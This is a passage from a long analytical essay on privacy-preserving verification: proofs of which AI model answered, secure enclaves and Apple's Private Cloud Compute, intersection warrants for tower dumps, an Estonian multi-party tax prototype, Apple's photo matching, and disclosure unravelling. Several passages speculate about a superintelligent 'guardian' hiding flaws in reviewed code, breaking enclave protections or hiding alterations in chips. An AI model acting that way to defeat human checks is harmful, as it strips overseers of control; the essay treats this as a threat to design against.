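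| DeepProve | Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute; 1 to 3.7 seconds to check | Needs several machines to reach its top speed of 1,855 tokens a minute |
| FlashProve | Help Net Security, from Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor; 18.78 MB proof; 17 seconds to check | At most 1,024 tokens of text; no random choice of words |
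| Sable | Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 134.8 MiB proof; about 19 seconds to check | Not zero-knowledge |

The speeds are hard to compare because the systems prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request. Solberg, whose company MoonMath.ai develops the rival Sable, notes that FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also processes requests in batches of 24. At 1,024 tokens per request and about 111 tokens a second, a batch takes about 220 seconds, so a customer could wait several minutes for a proof despite the high average speed.

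FlashProve also can't yet certify answers as companies normally produce them. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies generated with ordinary decimal arithmetic to the whole-number model's preferred words, and none matched at every position. A failed check might therefore mean that the provider swapped the model, or only that it ran the right model in the usual way. Most chatbots also choose at random among likely words, and FlashProve does not check that choice.

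Zero-knowledge proofs also leave a gap between data and world. A customer has to get the commitment to the weights from someone other than the provider. Otherwise, as Ticong points out, the customer has no independent way to identify the model. A dishonest company could commit to a cheap model, give it the name of an expensive one, and supply valid proofs indefinitely. A valid proof also doesn't show that the answer is accurate or the model safe.

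### Proofs that leak

A proof can be sound without hiding anything, as Sable shows. Each of its proofs reveals 153 randomly chosen groups of values, out of about 4.2 million, from an encoded version of the weights. The encoding has twice as many values as the weights, and any half of them are enough to reconstruct the rest. Solberg calculates that after roughly 19,000 proofs a customer would hold half the values and could recover every weight. He therefore recommends the present system only for models whose weights are already public.

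FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Its commitment can serve only about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat a 39-minute setup. Infobae relays a warning from Anthropic that proof generation time might leak information about the weights. The formal definition of zero knowledge doesn't cover this leak, because the verifier's view normally contains the messages but not the time between them. A guardian with very precise sensors could probably measure much more than the time.

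Adding zero knowledge to a sound system may take little extra work. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, says his company's method adds about 3 per cent to the prover's work, although the method relies on thirty pages of new arguments that nobody has yet peer-reviewed. Proving that a system is zero-knowledge can be harder. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, aims to prove answers from models as companies actually run them, including their random choices, but lists the simulator for one new part of the system as an open problem. Until somebody constructs that simulator, the claim that this part reveals nothing is unproven.

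Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. But Help Net Security reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code agree. Anyone relying on the system would have to compare them.

### Who pays for the proof

The prover does most of the computation. Anthropic found that FlashProve used about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary processing, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number model, and that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A guardian that demanded a proof for every answer from every company would multiply the world's spending on running these models many times over, so it would more plausibly ask for proofs of a random sample.

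Some methods need less computation than full proofs but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to the intermediate values of a computation, then opens a few that the verifier picks at random. This takes milliseconds, while full proofs take minutes. A cheating prover is more likely to escape any single check, so the method works best where there are many checks or heavy penalties. The prover must still cooperate by making the commitment and opening the values.

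Companies may have reasons to cooperate. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop account published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes proofs of which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. Developers could use such proofs to detect insiders or intruders who tamper with their models. But a company secretly running a forbidden model has reason to refuse, and no one else can make the proof without the model's weights.

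## Secure enclaves: who holds the machine and who checks it

An enclave can check the same kind of narrow claim as a zero-knowledge proof, usually with far less computation. The program runs on the real data at close to normal speed, without FlashProve's seventyfold overhead, and the chip then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Anyone who relies on that statement has to trust the chip and the company that made it.

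Suppose a laboratory agrees to let a program search its purchase records for dangerous materials, but the program runs on a computer whose owner the laboratory distrusts. The owner could normally read everything through the operating system, which has access to every program's memory. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes how Intel tried to prevent this with its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which are meant to keep a computation secret and correct even if all the machine's most privileged software is malicious.

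### How the laboratory checks a distant machine

Slightly simplified, the procedure has six steps.

1. The owner starts the program, and the processor puts it in a region of memory that no other software can read, including the operating system.
2. As the program loads, the processor computes its hash, h.
3. The chip holds a private signing key. The manufacturer has signed a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
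4. The laboratory sends a fresh random number, n. The program creates a pair of encryption keys inside the enclave, and the chip signs h, n and the new public key p together. This signed message is the attestation.
5. The laboratory checks the manufacturer's certificate and the chip's signature, confirms that n is the number it just sent, and compares h with the hash of the program it agreed to.
6. If everything matches, the laboratory encrypts its records with p and sends them. Only the program in the enclave has the private key that opens them.

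Without n, the owner could replay an old attestation from before he changed the program. Without p in the signed message, he could pass on a genuine attestation with his own encryption key and read the records.

The laboratory can also choose which hardware to accept. According to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, an attestation certifies the processor model and the version of its built-in instructions, so the laboratory could reject a chip that lacks a security update. But the attestation doesn't show where the processor is, so an operator can produce a valid one from a basement as easily as from a guarded data centre.

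### When the laboratory keeps the machine

The watched party, such as a laboratory, can keep the enclave on its own premises. The laboratory then runs the search itself, the enclave attests to the guardian, and only the answer leaves the building. The guardian can check the attestation before it sends the enclave an encrypted list of dangerous materials, so that a would-be poisoner on the staff couldn't use the list to find out which materials to avoid. But the laboratory couldn't read the list either, so it couldn't tell whether the list included banned books as well as toxins. As a safeguard, the enclave's program could accept only lists signed by an outside body.

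This arrangement supports premise 1, because the laboratory must install the machine, load its true purchase records and leave the hardware intact. As with a zero-knowledge proof, a valid answer doesn't show that the records are complete. The laboratory could take part unknowingly only if somebody had built the enclave into equipment it bought for another purpose.

### When the guardian keeps the machine

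Alternatively, the watcher keeps the enclave, which attests to the watched party what program it is running. The laboratory checks that the guardian's computer will run only the agreed search, then sends it the records. The messaging service Signal uses enclaves in roughly this way. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security practitioner's blog, credits Signal with building systems that hide who is contacting whom even from Signal's own servers.

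With enclaves, the watched party's knowledge of the guardian matters more. A laboratory that has never heard of the guardian can't send the random number in step 4 and doesn't know which hash to expect in step 5. It also can't withhold its records until step 6 if the guardian's sensors have already copied them. A hidden guardian could still run an enclave, but nobody else would check the attestation.

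An open guardian might also gain little from a secure enclave. If it collects records through its own sensors and then feeds them into the enclave, the enclave can at most limit how those records are used. It limits what the guardian collects only if the data arrive encrypted and nothing outside the enclave can decrypt them.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs a well-documented system in which the company that could watch also controls the machines. Some requests to Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers, need a model too large for the device, so they go to a server that must see them unencrypted to answer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a promise of privacy is weak in this situation because outsiders generally can't verify that a service keeps no logs, and a new version of the software could start logging without their noticing.

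Apple's solution, introduced in 2024, is a server without the usual tools that let administrators log in and look around. It deletes each request after answering it. Apple's Secure Enclave is only the part of the chip that protects the keys, while the whole server does the job of the enclave in the six steps.

The user's phone checks the servers. It encrypts each request so that only servers whose attestation hashes match a release in a public log can open it. Apple can add releases to the log but can't remove one without detection.

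Apple publishes the compiled software for every release it uses, along with the source code of some components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a recent enough Mac run the server software, compare it with the log and modify it to see how it behaves. The company pays up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. Few users will do any of this, but they benefit if others do. Google hired a security firm, NCC Group, to review its comparable service. The firm spent 21 person-days reviewing the architecture before examining selected components in more detail (NCC Group, 2025).

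Apple allows itself up to 90 days between entering a release in the log and publishing the software. A phone may therefore send data to a server whose software no outsider has yet examined. The log can't prevent harm during that period, but it stops Apple from later publishing a less harmful version and claiming it was the one that ran.

The system also makes it hard to single out one user. Requests carry no personal identifiers, a relay run by another company hides the sender's internet address, and each phone encrypts its request for only some of the servers. These measures would prevent an attacker who controlled one server from steering a chosen person's requests to it. A guardian could copy only part of this design. If its search found a weapons laboratory, the guardian would need to know which one, so the program would have to reveal the sender's identity when it found a match.

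### What Apple's users still have to trust

Apple approves the server software, certifies the servers and writes the phone software that checks them. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". If Apple were dishonest, it could certify a machine that lacked the protections.

Apple has brought in outsiders to make this less likely. Before sealing each server, it takes high-resolution images of the components, and it examines the server again at the data centre while an independent observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) has also published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined the company's claims about its controls for preparing the servers. Users can't repeat these inspections, so they depend on the inspectors' reports about the hardware.

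In June 2026, Apple announced that it would extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). The servers there combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, for any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be able to forge it alone. Apple still has sole control over which software its devices will trust. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

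A month later, MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported that Apple was adding a pop-up that asks for the user's consent before data goes to Google. Attestation doesn't depend on the pop-up, because the phone can check a server without notifying the user.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

A matching hash shows that the enclave is running the approved program, but that program might still contain a hidden instruction to copy the laboratory's records elsewhere. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever leak its input. Engineers avoid this problem by writing short programs whose behaviour they can prove.

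People would be wise to write the guardian's search program themselves, since a superintelligence could presumably hide a flaw that no human reviewer would find. A short program can compare purchases with a list, but judging whether an unusual experiment is dangerous would probably take a large AI model. A hash would show reviewers only that nobody had changed the model's billions of weights since they approved them, so they would still have to work out how the model might behave.

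Attestation can also miss changes to the machine. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj found a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that let a tampered server pass attestation. Apple paid him $150,000 and fixed the flaw. He tested in Apple's public research environment, which is some evidence that opening the system to outsiders makes it safer.

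Attestation also cannot show that no other copy of the data exists. It covers particular software on a particular machine. The laboratory's records may also be in a backup, with a supplier, or in the memory of a guardian that read them through a camera. The approved program itself might keep a copy. *Innovative Technology for Attestation and Sealing*, a 2013 paper on Intel's design, describes how enclave software can encrypt data for storage outside the enclave so that only the same software can open it later. Apple's servers limit what they retain by discarding their storage keys at every restart.

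Finally, the check assumes that the manufacturer is honest and that its chips keep their keys secret. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated leading enclaves from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fixes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD has nonetheless announced fixes for a different flaw that also requires physical access to exploit, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

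The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents computers in a well-guarded data centre, but it suits a guardian poorly. A guilty laboratory that keeps the machine can tamper with it in private. If the guardian keeps it instead, people have to hope that a superintelligence can't break the enclave's protections, even though university researchers have already done so.

Apple assumes that a sufficiently skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server, and tries to limit how much could be taken from any one server. Another option is to guard the machine jointly or to record who touches it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025), for example, proposes linking attestations to tamper-evident cameras and access logs in AI data centres.

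### If the guardian makes the chips

A guardian that designed or manufactured the chips could read the laboratory's data without breaking into one. In step 5 the laboratory checks a certificate from the manufacturer, and whoever holds the manufacturer's private key can issue one for a chip that doesn't exist. The guardian could then sign the hash of the approved program and attach its own encryption key. The attestation would pass the laboratory's check, and the guardian could read everything the laboratory sent.

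*OpenPcc* (2026) makes a similar point about private clouds run by ordinary companies, where a provider that controls both the hardware and the software can bypass every protection and read its users' data. If a guardian controlled both, people might still have good reasons to trust it, but its attestation would be no better evidence than its word.

Independent inspection of the chips could change this, and a public design would make inspection easier. Costan, Lebedev and Devadas argue in *Secure Processors Part I* that a transparent and well-scrutinised approach can give practical guarantees at reasonable cost. They present Sanctum, a secure processor from MIT, as a stronger alternative to SGX against software attacks. Commercial chips are often harder to study. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an analysis of NVIDIA's protected graphics chips, calls them a major step forward but finds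 that their proprietary components make security analysis difficult.

Even if the chip's design were public, inspectors would have to confirm that the factory had followed it. Examining a chip thoroughly can destroy it, so they would probably take a random sample. If the guardian had a million servers and had tampered with one, inspectors who took apart 300 would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it.

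Those odds matter less if each laboratory's records go to a random server, since a single tampered server would then receive only about a millionth of the records. To read half of them, the guardian would have to tamper with half the servers, and inspectors who opened ten at random would miss the fraud about once in 1,024 attempts. Random assignment and random inspection therefore work well together, provided that people control both and can recognise a tampered chip. It is doubtful that they could recognise an alteration designed by a superintelligence, because a modern processor has billions of transistors in which to hide it.

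It would be safer if people made the chips, preferably at two independent companies whose keys must both sign every attestation. The guardian would then have to leave advanced chip factories under human control. Tegmark's gatekeeper might well refuse, because anyone trying to build a rival superintelligence would need those factories.

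## Who has to take part: the person, the device or the record keeper

An employee who gives a urine sample for a drug test takes part in the check and knows who asked for it. She may not know which drugs the laboratory is looking for, and she may have agreed only to keep her job. The word "cooperation" covers four separate things: taking part, knowing that there is a verifier, knowing what claim the verifier is checking, and freely consenting.

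Premise 1 of the argument for openness requires only that whoever holds the information takes part. Premise 2 adds the other three requirements. If phones and phone companies can carry out the methods without the people concerned knowing, a hidden guardian might be able to use them too.

### One phone near three robberies

In 2009 and 2010 two men, whom the FBI called the High Country Bandits, robbed a series of rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. A witness saw one of them using a mobile phone, so the FBI obtained "tower dumps", lists of every phone that connected to a given mobile tower during a given period. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* reports about 150,000 numbers on three lists, with only one number on all three. Lux (2020), in *Privacy in the Dumps*, counts four lists and two matching numbers, both belonging to the robbers. On either count, nearly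 everyone whose number the FBI took had nothing to do with the robberies.

Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed the method Garfinkel described in his talk, which would have given the FBI only the matching phone numbers. They call the legal order behind it an intersection warrant. The method combines two kinds of encryption. ElGamal encryption is randomised, so it gives a different result each time for the same phone number, and nobody can match entries on the stored lists. Pohlig–Hellman encryption always gives the same result for the same number, which makes matching possible.

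Several government agencies have to work together. In the version that Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* describes, they are the court that approved the search, the FBI, and a body answerable to the legislature. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, set out the procedure:

1. A repository stores the phone records, with every number encrypted under the ElGamal keys of all the agencies.
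2. The agencies agree on which lists to compare and retrieve them.
3. The first agency removes its own ElGamal layer from each entry, adds a Pohlig–Hellman layer with a temporary key, and passes the lists on. Each of the others does the same. The remaining layers keep the numbers hidden throughout.
4. Once only Pohlig–Hellman layers remain, equal numbers look equal. The agencies can now see which entries are on every list, and how many there are.
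5. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can decrypt anything. Otherwise the agencies together decrypt the matching entries and no others.

The procedure works because the order of the encryption layers doesn't matter. Pohlig–Hellman encrypts a number by raising it to a secret power. Working modulo 23 again, suppose a phone number is 6 and two agencies have the secret exponents 3 and 5. The first agency turns 6 into 6³ = 216, which leaves a remainder of 9, and the second turns 9 into 9⁵, which leaves 8. In the opposite order, 6⁵ leaves 2, and 2³ is again 8. So the phone number 6 becomes 8 on every list, while the phone number 3 becomes 12. Anyone who sees an 8 on all three lists knows that the lists share a phone number, but not which one.

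Segal and colleagues ran the method on 150,000 encrypted entries, the same number the FBI had collected. Their original program took 116 minutes and an improved one took 10.5. If the FBI had used the method, it would have learned one or two phone numbers instead of 150,000.

The callers do nothing in this procedure except carry their phones, which check in with nearby towers even when no one makes a call. The custodian of the records takes part on their behalf. Feigenbaum and Ford write in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols* that the custodian could be the phone company or some other approved organisation. A company that routinely deposited encrypted records from all its towers wouldn't need to know which crime the agencies were investigating. It would need to know which public keys to use, but not necessarily who they belonged to.

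Segal and colleagues' openness principle requires any procedure that involves private information about people not under suspicion to be unclassified and set out in public law, although the details of an investigation can stay secret. Feigenbaum and Ford add that the authorities should eventually notify the people they target. These demands are about democracy, since the encryption would work equally well under a secret law.

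However, secrecy would make it harder to check that the keyholders are independent. Anyone who controlled all the keys could decrypt all 150,000 numbers. Feigenbaum and Ford also report the objection that a compliant court could set the limit on matches so high that the agencies decrypt everything. They reply that surveillance works this way now but doesn't have to.

### The Estonian tax prototype

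Phone companies hold records about other people, but a similar proposal in Estonia concerned companies' records of their own business. The government was losing over 220 million euros a year to value-added tax evasion. Parliament passed a law requiring companies to report their larger dealings with one another so that the tax board could look for mismatches. The president blocked the law in 2013, partly because the resulting database would have contained nearly all the country's business secrets.

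In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe a prototype meant to remove that objection. It used secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Each company's software would split every figure into three shares and send one to each of three servers, run by the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a state registry centre.

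A simple way to split a figure is to choose random numbers that add up to it. A company could split an invoice of 1,200 euros into 4,735, 8,021 and 8,444, which add up to 21,200, or 1,200 modulo 10,000. Any two of these shares together reveal nothing about the amount. If three servers each hold one share of every invoice and add up their own shares, the three results are shares of the total, so the servers can add figures that none of them has seen. Comparing two hidden totals is harder and requires the servers to exchange messages.

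The prototype flagged a company that declared buying more from a supplier than the supplier declared selling to it. The tax board would see only risk scores, and could then request detailed records from companies with high scores.

Garfinkel believed that the Estonian government had used this system, but Bogdanov and colleagues report only an evaluation. The president accepted a revised version of the law, and the tax board continued developing a system without the encryption. *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies*, an undated page from the developer, Cybernetica, describes tests on cloud servers but no use by the tax board. The underlying software did work on real records. *Students and Taxes* (2016) describes how statisticians used it to link Estonian tax and university data supplied by government bodies.

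The tax board was concerned about the prototype's speed. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that it would need ten days to process a month of data, about 50 million transactions, while the board was used to processing tax returns in three days. The board's analysts also worried that they would have to share their methods for spotting fraud, because the efficient systems of the time required every party running a server to know what the servers were computing, and one of those parties represented the companies under investigation.

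A guardian would have the same worry about its list of warning signs of a secret weapons laboratory. But Bogdanov and colleagues treat this as a limit on efficiency, since methods that hide the computation itself were possible but too slow. The servers' operators need to know the claim because hiding it takes too long, and a superintelligence might well find a faster way.

The companies would have taken part because the reporting law required it. Many had opposed the law, but the cryptography would have worked even if they still did.

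### Does a record keeper's help count as consent?

A phone company that hands over encrypted records hasn't asked its customers. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the reasoning that people agree to such disclosure by choosing to use a phone. The police had obtained location records from Google to find a bank robber. Google's service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, and the court noted that most users did not know the police could get the data. It held that people do not share such information, in the ordinary sense, merely by doing what phone users normally do.

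A second ruling challenges the idea that a search is harmless to everyone whose record stays hidden. In August 2026 Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, held that no warrant for a tower dump can be constitutional. *Signal Lost* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that prosecutors had narrowed their request to phones that connected to at least two of the named towers. Reeves was not persuaded, because the phone companies would still have to search every record to find those phones. His reasoning seems to apply to intersection warrants too, since computers would process just as many innocent people's records. The ruling binds no other court, and another judge might reasonably give more weight to the fact that no official could read those people's records under an intersection warrant.

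Record keepers can also lose the ability to help. In July 2025 Google moved its users' location histories from its servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants of the kind used in the Chatrie case. Checking those records would now require the phones to take part.

### Apple's plan to match photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced a system in which phones would do that. It was meant to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage. The system relied on private set intersection, a family of methods, including the intersection warrant, by which parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In Apple's version only one side learned the result. Alamati, Branco and colleagues define a similar version in *Laconic Private Set Intersection and Applications*, in which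 a server learns a user's item if it is in the server's set and otherwise learns nothing.

The phone first computed a fingerprint of each photo with a perceptual hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when somebody resizes or compresses the image.

A simplified version of the matching step uses the same arithmetic as the phone numbers. Suppose a banned image has the fingerprint 6 and Apple's secret exponent is 3. Apple computes 6³, which leaves 9, and puts 9 in a table on every phone. For each photo, the phone picks a random exponent, here 5. It raises the table entry to that power, computing 9⁵, which leaves 8, and uses 8 as the key to lock a small file about the photo. It also raises the photo's fingerprint to that power and sends the result to Apple with the locked file.

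If the photo's fingerprint is 6, the phone sends 6⁵ = 2. Apple raises 2 to its secret exponent and gets 8, which opens the file. If the fingerprint is 3, the phone sends 3⁵ = 13, Apple computes 13³ = 12, and the file stays locked. The phone does the same thing in both cases. Because it doesn't have Apple's exponent, it can't determine whether the photo matched, and its owner can't work out from the table which images are on the list.

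Apple set the initial threshold at about 30 matching photos, below which it could see nothing. It enforced the threshold with secret sharing, a method that works like drawing a line through points. Suppose the threshold were two and the key to the photos were 7. The phone could choose the line y = 7 + 3x and put a different point from it in each file, such as (1, 10) and (2, 13). One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn from it to any possible key on the vertical axis. Two points determine the line, which crosses that axis at 7. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

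The threshold protects people from chance errors. If one harmless photo in a million matched by mistake, somebody with 10,000 photos would have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one false match. Her chance of 30 false matches would be less than one in 10⁹⁰ if the errors were independent. They might not be, because the nearly identical photos in a burst could all produce the same false match. Apple therefore planned to have a person review each case before reporting anyone.

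### A list that nobody outside can read

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) object in general to scanning on people's own devices. They argue that it creates serious risks for all of society, that its help to the police is doubtful at best, and that it can fail, be evaded and be abused. They also reject the idea that doing part of the scanning on the phone makes it safer.

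Apple's system could be abused in the same way as the encrypted list in a laboratory's enclave, because an entry for a banned political leaflet would look like any other. Owners could choose to avoid the check by not uploading photos to iCloud, but so could the people Apple wanted to catch. A guardian looking for weapons could hardly make its checks optional.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, after widespread criticism, and abandoned it in December 2022.

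*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes ways for the public to check such a system without seeing the list. Outside groups, such as child-protection organisations, could certify that they had approved the list. The operator could prove that a particular lawful image is not on it. People whose photos had matched by mistake would eventually find out.

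With the same small numbers, such a proof might work as follows. Suppose a newspaper worries that its cartoon, which has the fingerprint 3, is on the list. Apple raises 3 to its secret exponent, also 3, and publishes the remainder, 4. It then uses a variant of Schnorr's protocol to prove that this is the same exponent it used for the table. Anyone can check that the table contains no 4, and the newspaper learns nothing about the other entries.

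This can rule out only images that somebody thinks to ask about. To believe the whole list is proper, people still have to trust the groups that approved it.

A hidden guardian couldn't offer such proofs, but it could still run the matching. The phone needs the table and the right software, while its owner doesn't have to do or know anything. Owners knew about Apple's plan because the company announced it. If Apple had secretly included the same program in an update, the protocol would have revealed the same matches and hidden the same photos, at least until somebody reverse-engineered the software.

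### When silence counts as an answer

Some information isn't on a phone or in a custodian's files, so the person herself has to act. She might do so because she wants to or because a law compels her. She might also face a subtler kind of pressure, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed in 1981 papers. They wrote about sellers who can prove how good their products are, but the argument applies to people too.

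Suppose five people have risk levels from 1 to 5, and each can prove her level at no cost. A guardian decides how closely to watch each person based on the level she proves. It treats anyone who stays silent as having the average level of all the silent people. Everyone wants to be watched as little as possible.

| Still silent | Silence counts as | Who gains by proving |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
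| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

At first, persons 1 and 2 do better by proving their levels than by being treated as a 3. Once they do, the average level of those left rises to 4, and person 3 has a reason to do the same. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the riskiest person is silent, and others can infer her level from her silence as surely as from a proof.

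Unravelling depends on proofs being easy to give. Suppose that giving a proof is as unpleasant as being treated as one level riskier. Person 1 still gains by giving one, and so does person 2 after her. But person 3 would then bear a total burden of 4, which is no better than being treated as a 4 for staying silent. Unravelling stops there, and persons 3, 4 and 5 stay silent. Zero-knowledge proofs make proving less unpleasant, partly because they reveal so little else. They can therefore protect privacy in each exchange while increasing the pressure on everyone to take part in such exchanges.

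In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) applies the argument to personal information. People with good credentials, clean medical records and high credit scores will want to show them, and others may then have to disclose as well, because silence looks bad. *Unraveling Privacy* describes disclosure as becoming less consensual and more coerced as a result. In *The Quantified Self* (The Health Care Blog, 2011), Peppet wonders whether people might some day have to track themselves to prove, for example, that they are good parents.

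The example of the five people shows why "coerced" is a fair word. Person 3 is treated as a 3 both before and after she proves her level, so she has given up her secret and gained nothing. She chose to prove it only because other people's proofs had made staying silent worse for her. One reasonable test of free consent is whether someone can refuse and be no worse off than before anybody asked, and she could not. The pressure may still be justified, as it is when a hospital won't employ a surgeon who declines to show her qualifications. But a good reason to override someone's wishes doesn't turn their compliance into consent.

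Unravelling also does not always reduce surveillance. If the guardian watches people in proportion to their supposed risk, total surveillance is 15 when all five are silent, because each is treated as a 3, and 15 when all the levels are known. The proofs only shift attention from the safest people to the most dangerous. The total falls if the guardian watches only people above a certain level, such as 4, and would otherwise have watched all five to be sure of catching the one person above it.

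Only an open guardian can directly pressure people to offer proofs, because they won't offer one to avoid the suspicion of a guardian they have never heard of.

### What the methods need

The table sets out what each method requires. The last three columns refer to the person or company that the check is about.

| Method | Who or what takes part | Must know of a verifier | Must know the claim | Must freely consent |
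|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection warrant | Phone companies or another custodian, and the agencies with keys | No | No | No |
| Estonian tax prototype | The companies and three server operators | Yes, since they submit the data | No, though the operators must if it is to run efficiently | No |
| Apple's photo matching | The phone and Apple's server | No | No | No |
| Pressure to prove | The person | Yes | Yes | No |

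In every method, someone or something with access to the information must take part, so premise 1 holds for evidence that, unlike the scent of explosives, doesn't reach an outside sensor. None of the methods requires free consent. Only some require knowledge, and often the custodian or the maker of the device needs it, not the person whose secret is at stake.

Premise 2 is therefore false as stated. It is closest to true for facts that only the watched person can supply, such as the contents of a paper notebook or a password she has memorised. For most of what people do with phones, banks and shops, a hidden guardian would need a record keeper's help or control of a device. If it controlled the device, it could also read everything on it, so the check would stay narrow only if the guardian restrained itself.

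## Whether the verifier has to be known

Suppose a hidden guardian overhears a customer using Schnorr's protocol to prove to a shop that she knows a secret number. The guardian reads all three messages and sees that the final check succeeds. But it has less reason than the shop to be convinced, because the customer and the shop might have agreed on the challenge beforehand and faked the rest, as the simulator does.

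More rounds don't remove this doubt. Suppose the guardian starts out thinking that the claim is as likely to be false as true, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the pair are working together. Repeated rounds will soon expose a customer who is lying on her own, but a dishonest pair will pass every time. That leaves a true claim, which had a 50 per cent chance at the start, and a false claim from a dishonest pair, which had 5 per cent. However many rounds the guardian hears, the chance that the claim is false never falls below 5/55, or one in eleven.

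A bystander can also be convinced if it has grounds to trust the challenge. It might see the shopkeeper roll an eleven-sided die after the customer has sent her first message. The bystander could also help choose the challenge. For example, the shop and the guardian could each fix a number in secret, say 9 and 6, and use the sum, 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Neither can control the total, so both can rely on it. The customer sees an ordinary challenge of 4 and doesn't realize that she is convincing the guardian as well as the shop.

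Cryptographers encountered this problem in undeniable signatures, which David Chaum and Hans van Antwerpen introduced in 1989. Nobody can check such a signature without the signer's help, so a software company could choose to confirm its signatures only for paying customers. In 1991 Yvo Desmedt and Moti Yung described how several people could share one confirmation by choosing the challenge together. Chaum (1991), in *Some Weaknesses of "Weaknesses of Undeniable Signatures"*, replied that their paper showed no significant weakness in the signatures. Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003) still took the attack seriously, and attributed it to the signer not knowing to whom she is proving the signature's validity.

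Under Premise 2, whoever carries out the watched party's share of a check must know that a verifier exists. The customer knows of a verifier, but not of the guardian, which is the one that matters here. The guardian still needs the shop's help, or control of the device that generates the shop's random numbers. With control of the device, it could convince itself without the customer or the shop knowing.

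### Proofs that anyone can check

A guardian doesn't need to interfere with anyone's random numbers if the prover makes a publicly verifiable proof, which anyone with a copy can check without talking to the prover. In *How To Prove Yourself* (1986), Fiat and Shamir describe the verifier's role in their interactive protocol as "passive but crucial". The verifier contributes only unpredictability, which a hash function can supply instead.

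In Schnorr's protocol, the prover would hash her first message, 8, together with the claim and use the result as her challenge. If it were 4, she would answer 9 as before and publish the whole record. Any reader can recompute the hash. The prover couldn't have prepared an answer to suit the challenge, because she had to choose the 8 before she could learn the challenge.

However, she can make many attempts in private and publish only one that succeeds. Fiat and Shamir consider a one-in-a-million chance of success low enough to deter most cheats in a live exchange, since nobody will present a forged passport at an airport on those odds. But a computer could quickly make a million private attempts, so for written proofs they raise the number of possible challenges from 2^20, about a million, to at least 2^72, about 5 × 10^21.

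In 1988 Manuel Blum, Paul Feldman and Silvio Micali showed another way to put zero-knowledge proofs in writing. The prover and her readers share a long string of random digits that none of them chose, such as the million digits the RAND Corporation published in a book. The string provides the unpredictability that would otherwise come from the verifier.

Written proofs give up the deniability that live proofs offer. After a live Schnorr proof, the customer can deny that it took place, since anyone could have invented the record. Fiat and Shamir point out that this can't be true of a strong signature. If everyone can recognise a valid signature and nobody can forge one, a reader couldn't have made it herself, so by definition it isn't zero-knowledge. Proofs based on a shared string do meet a definition of zero knowledge, but that definition lets the simulator invent the string, which a real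 reader can't do. Pass argues in *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* that such definitions therefore lose some of the spirit of the original and don't guarantee deniability. The secret stays hidden, but the proof can serve as evidence that somebody who had it took part.

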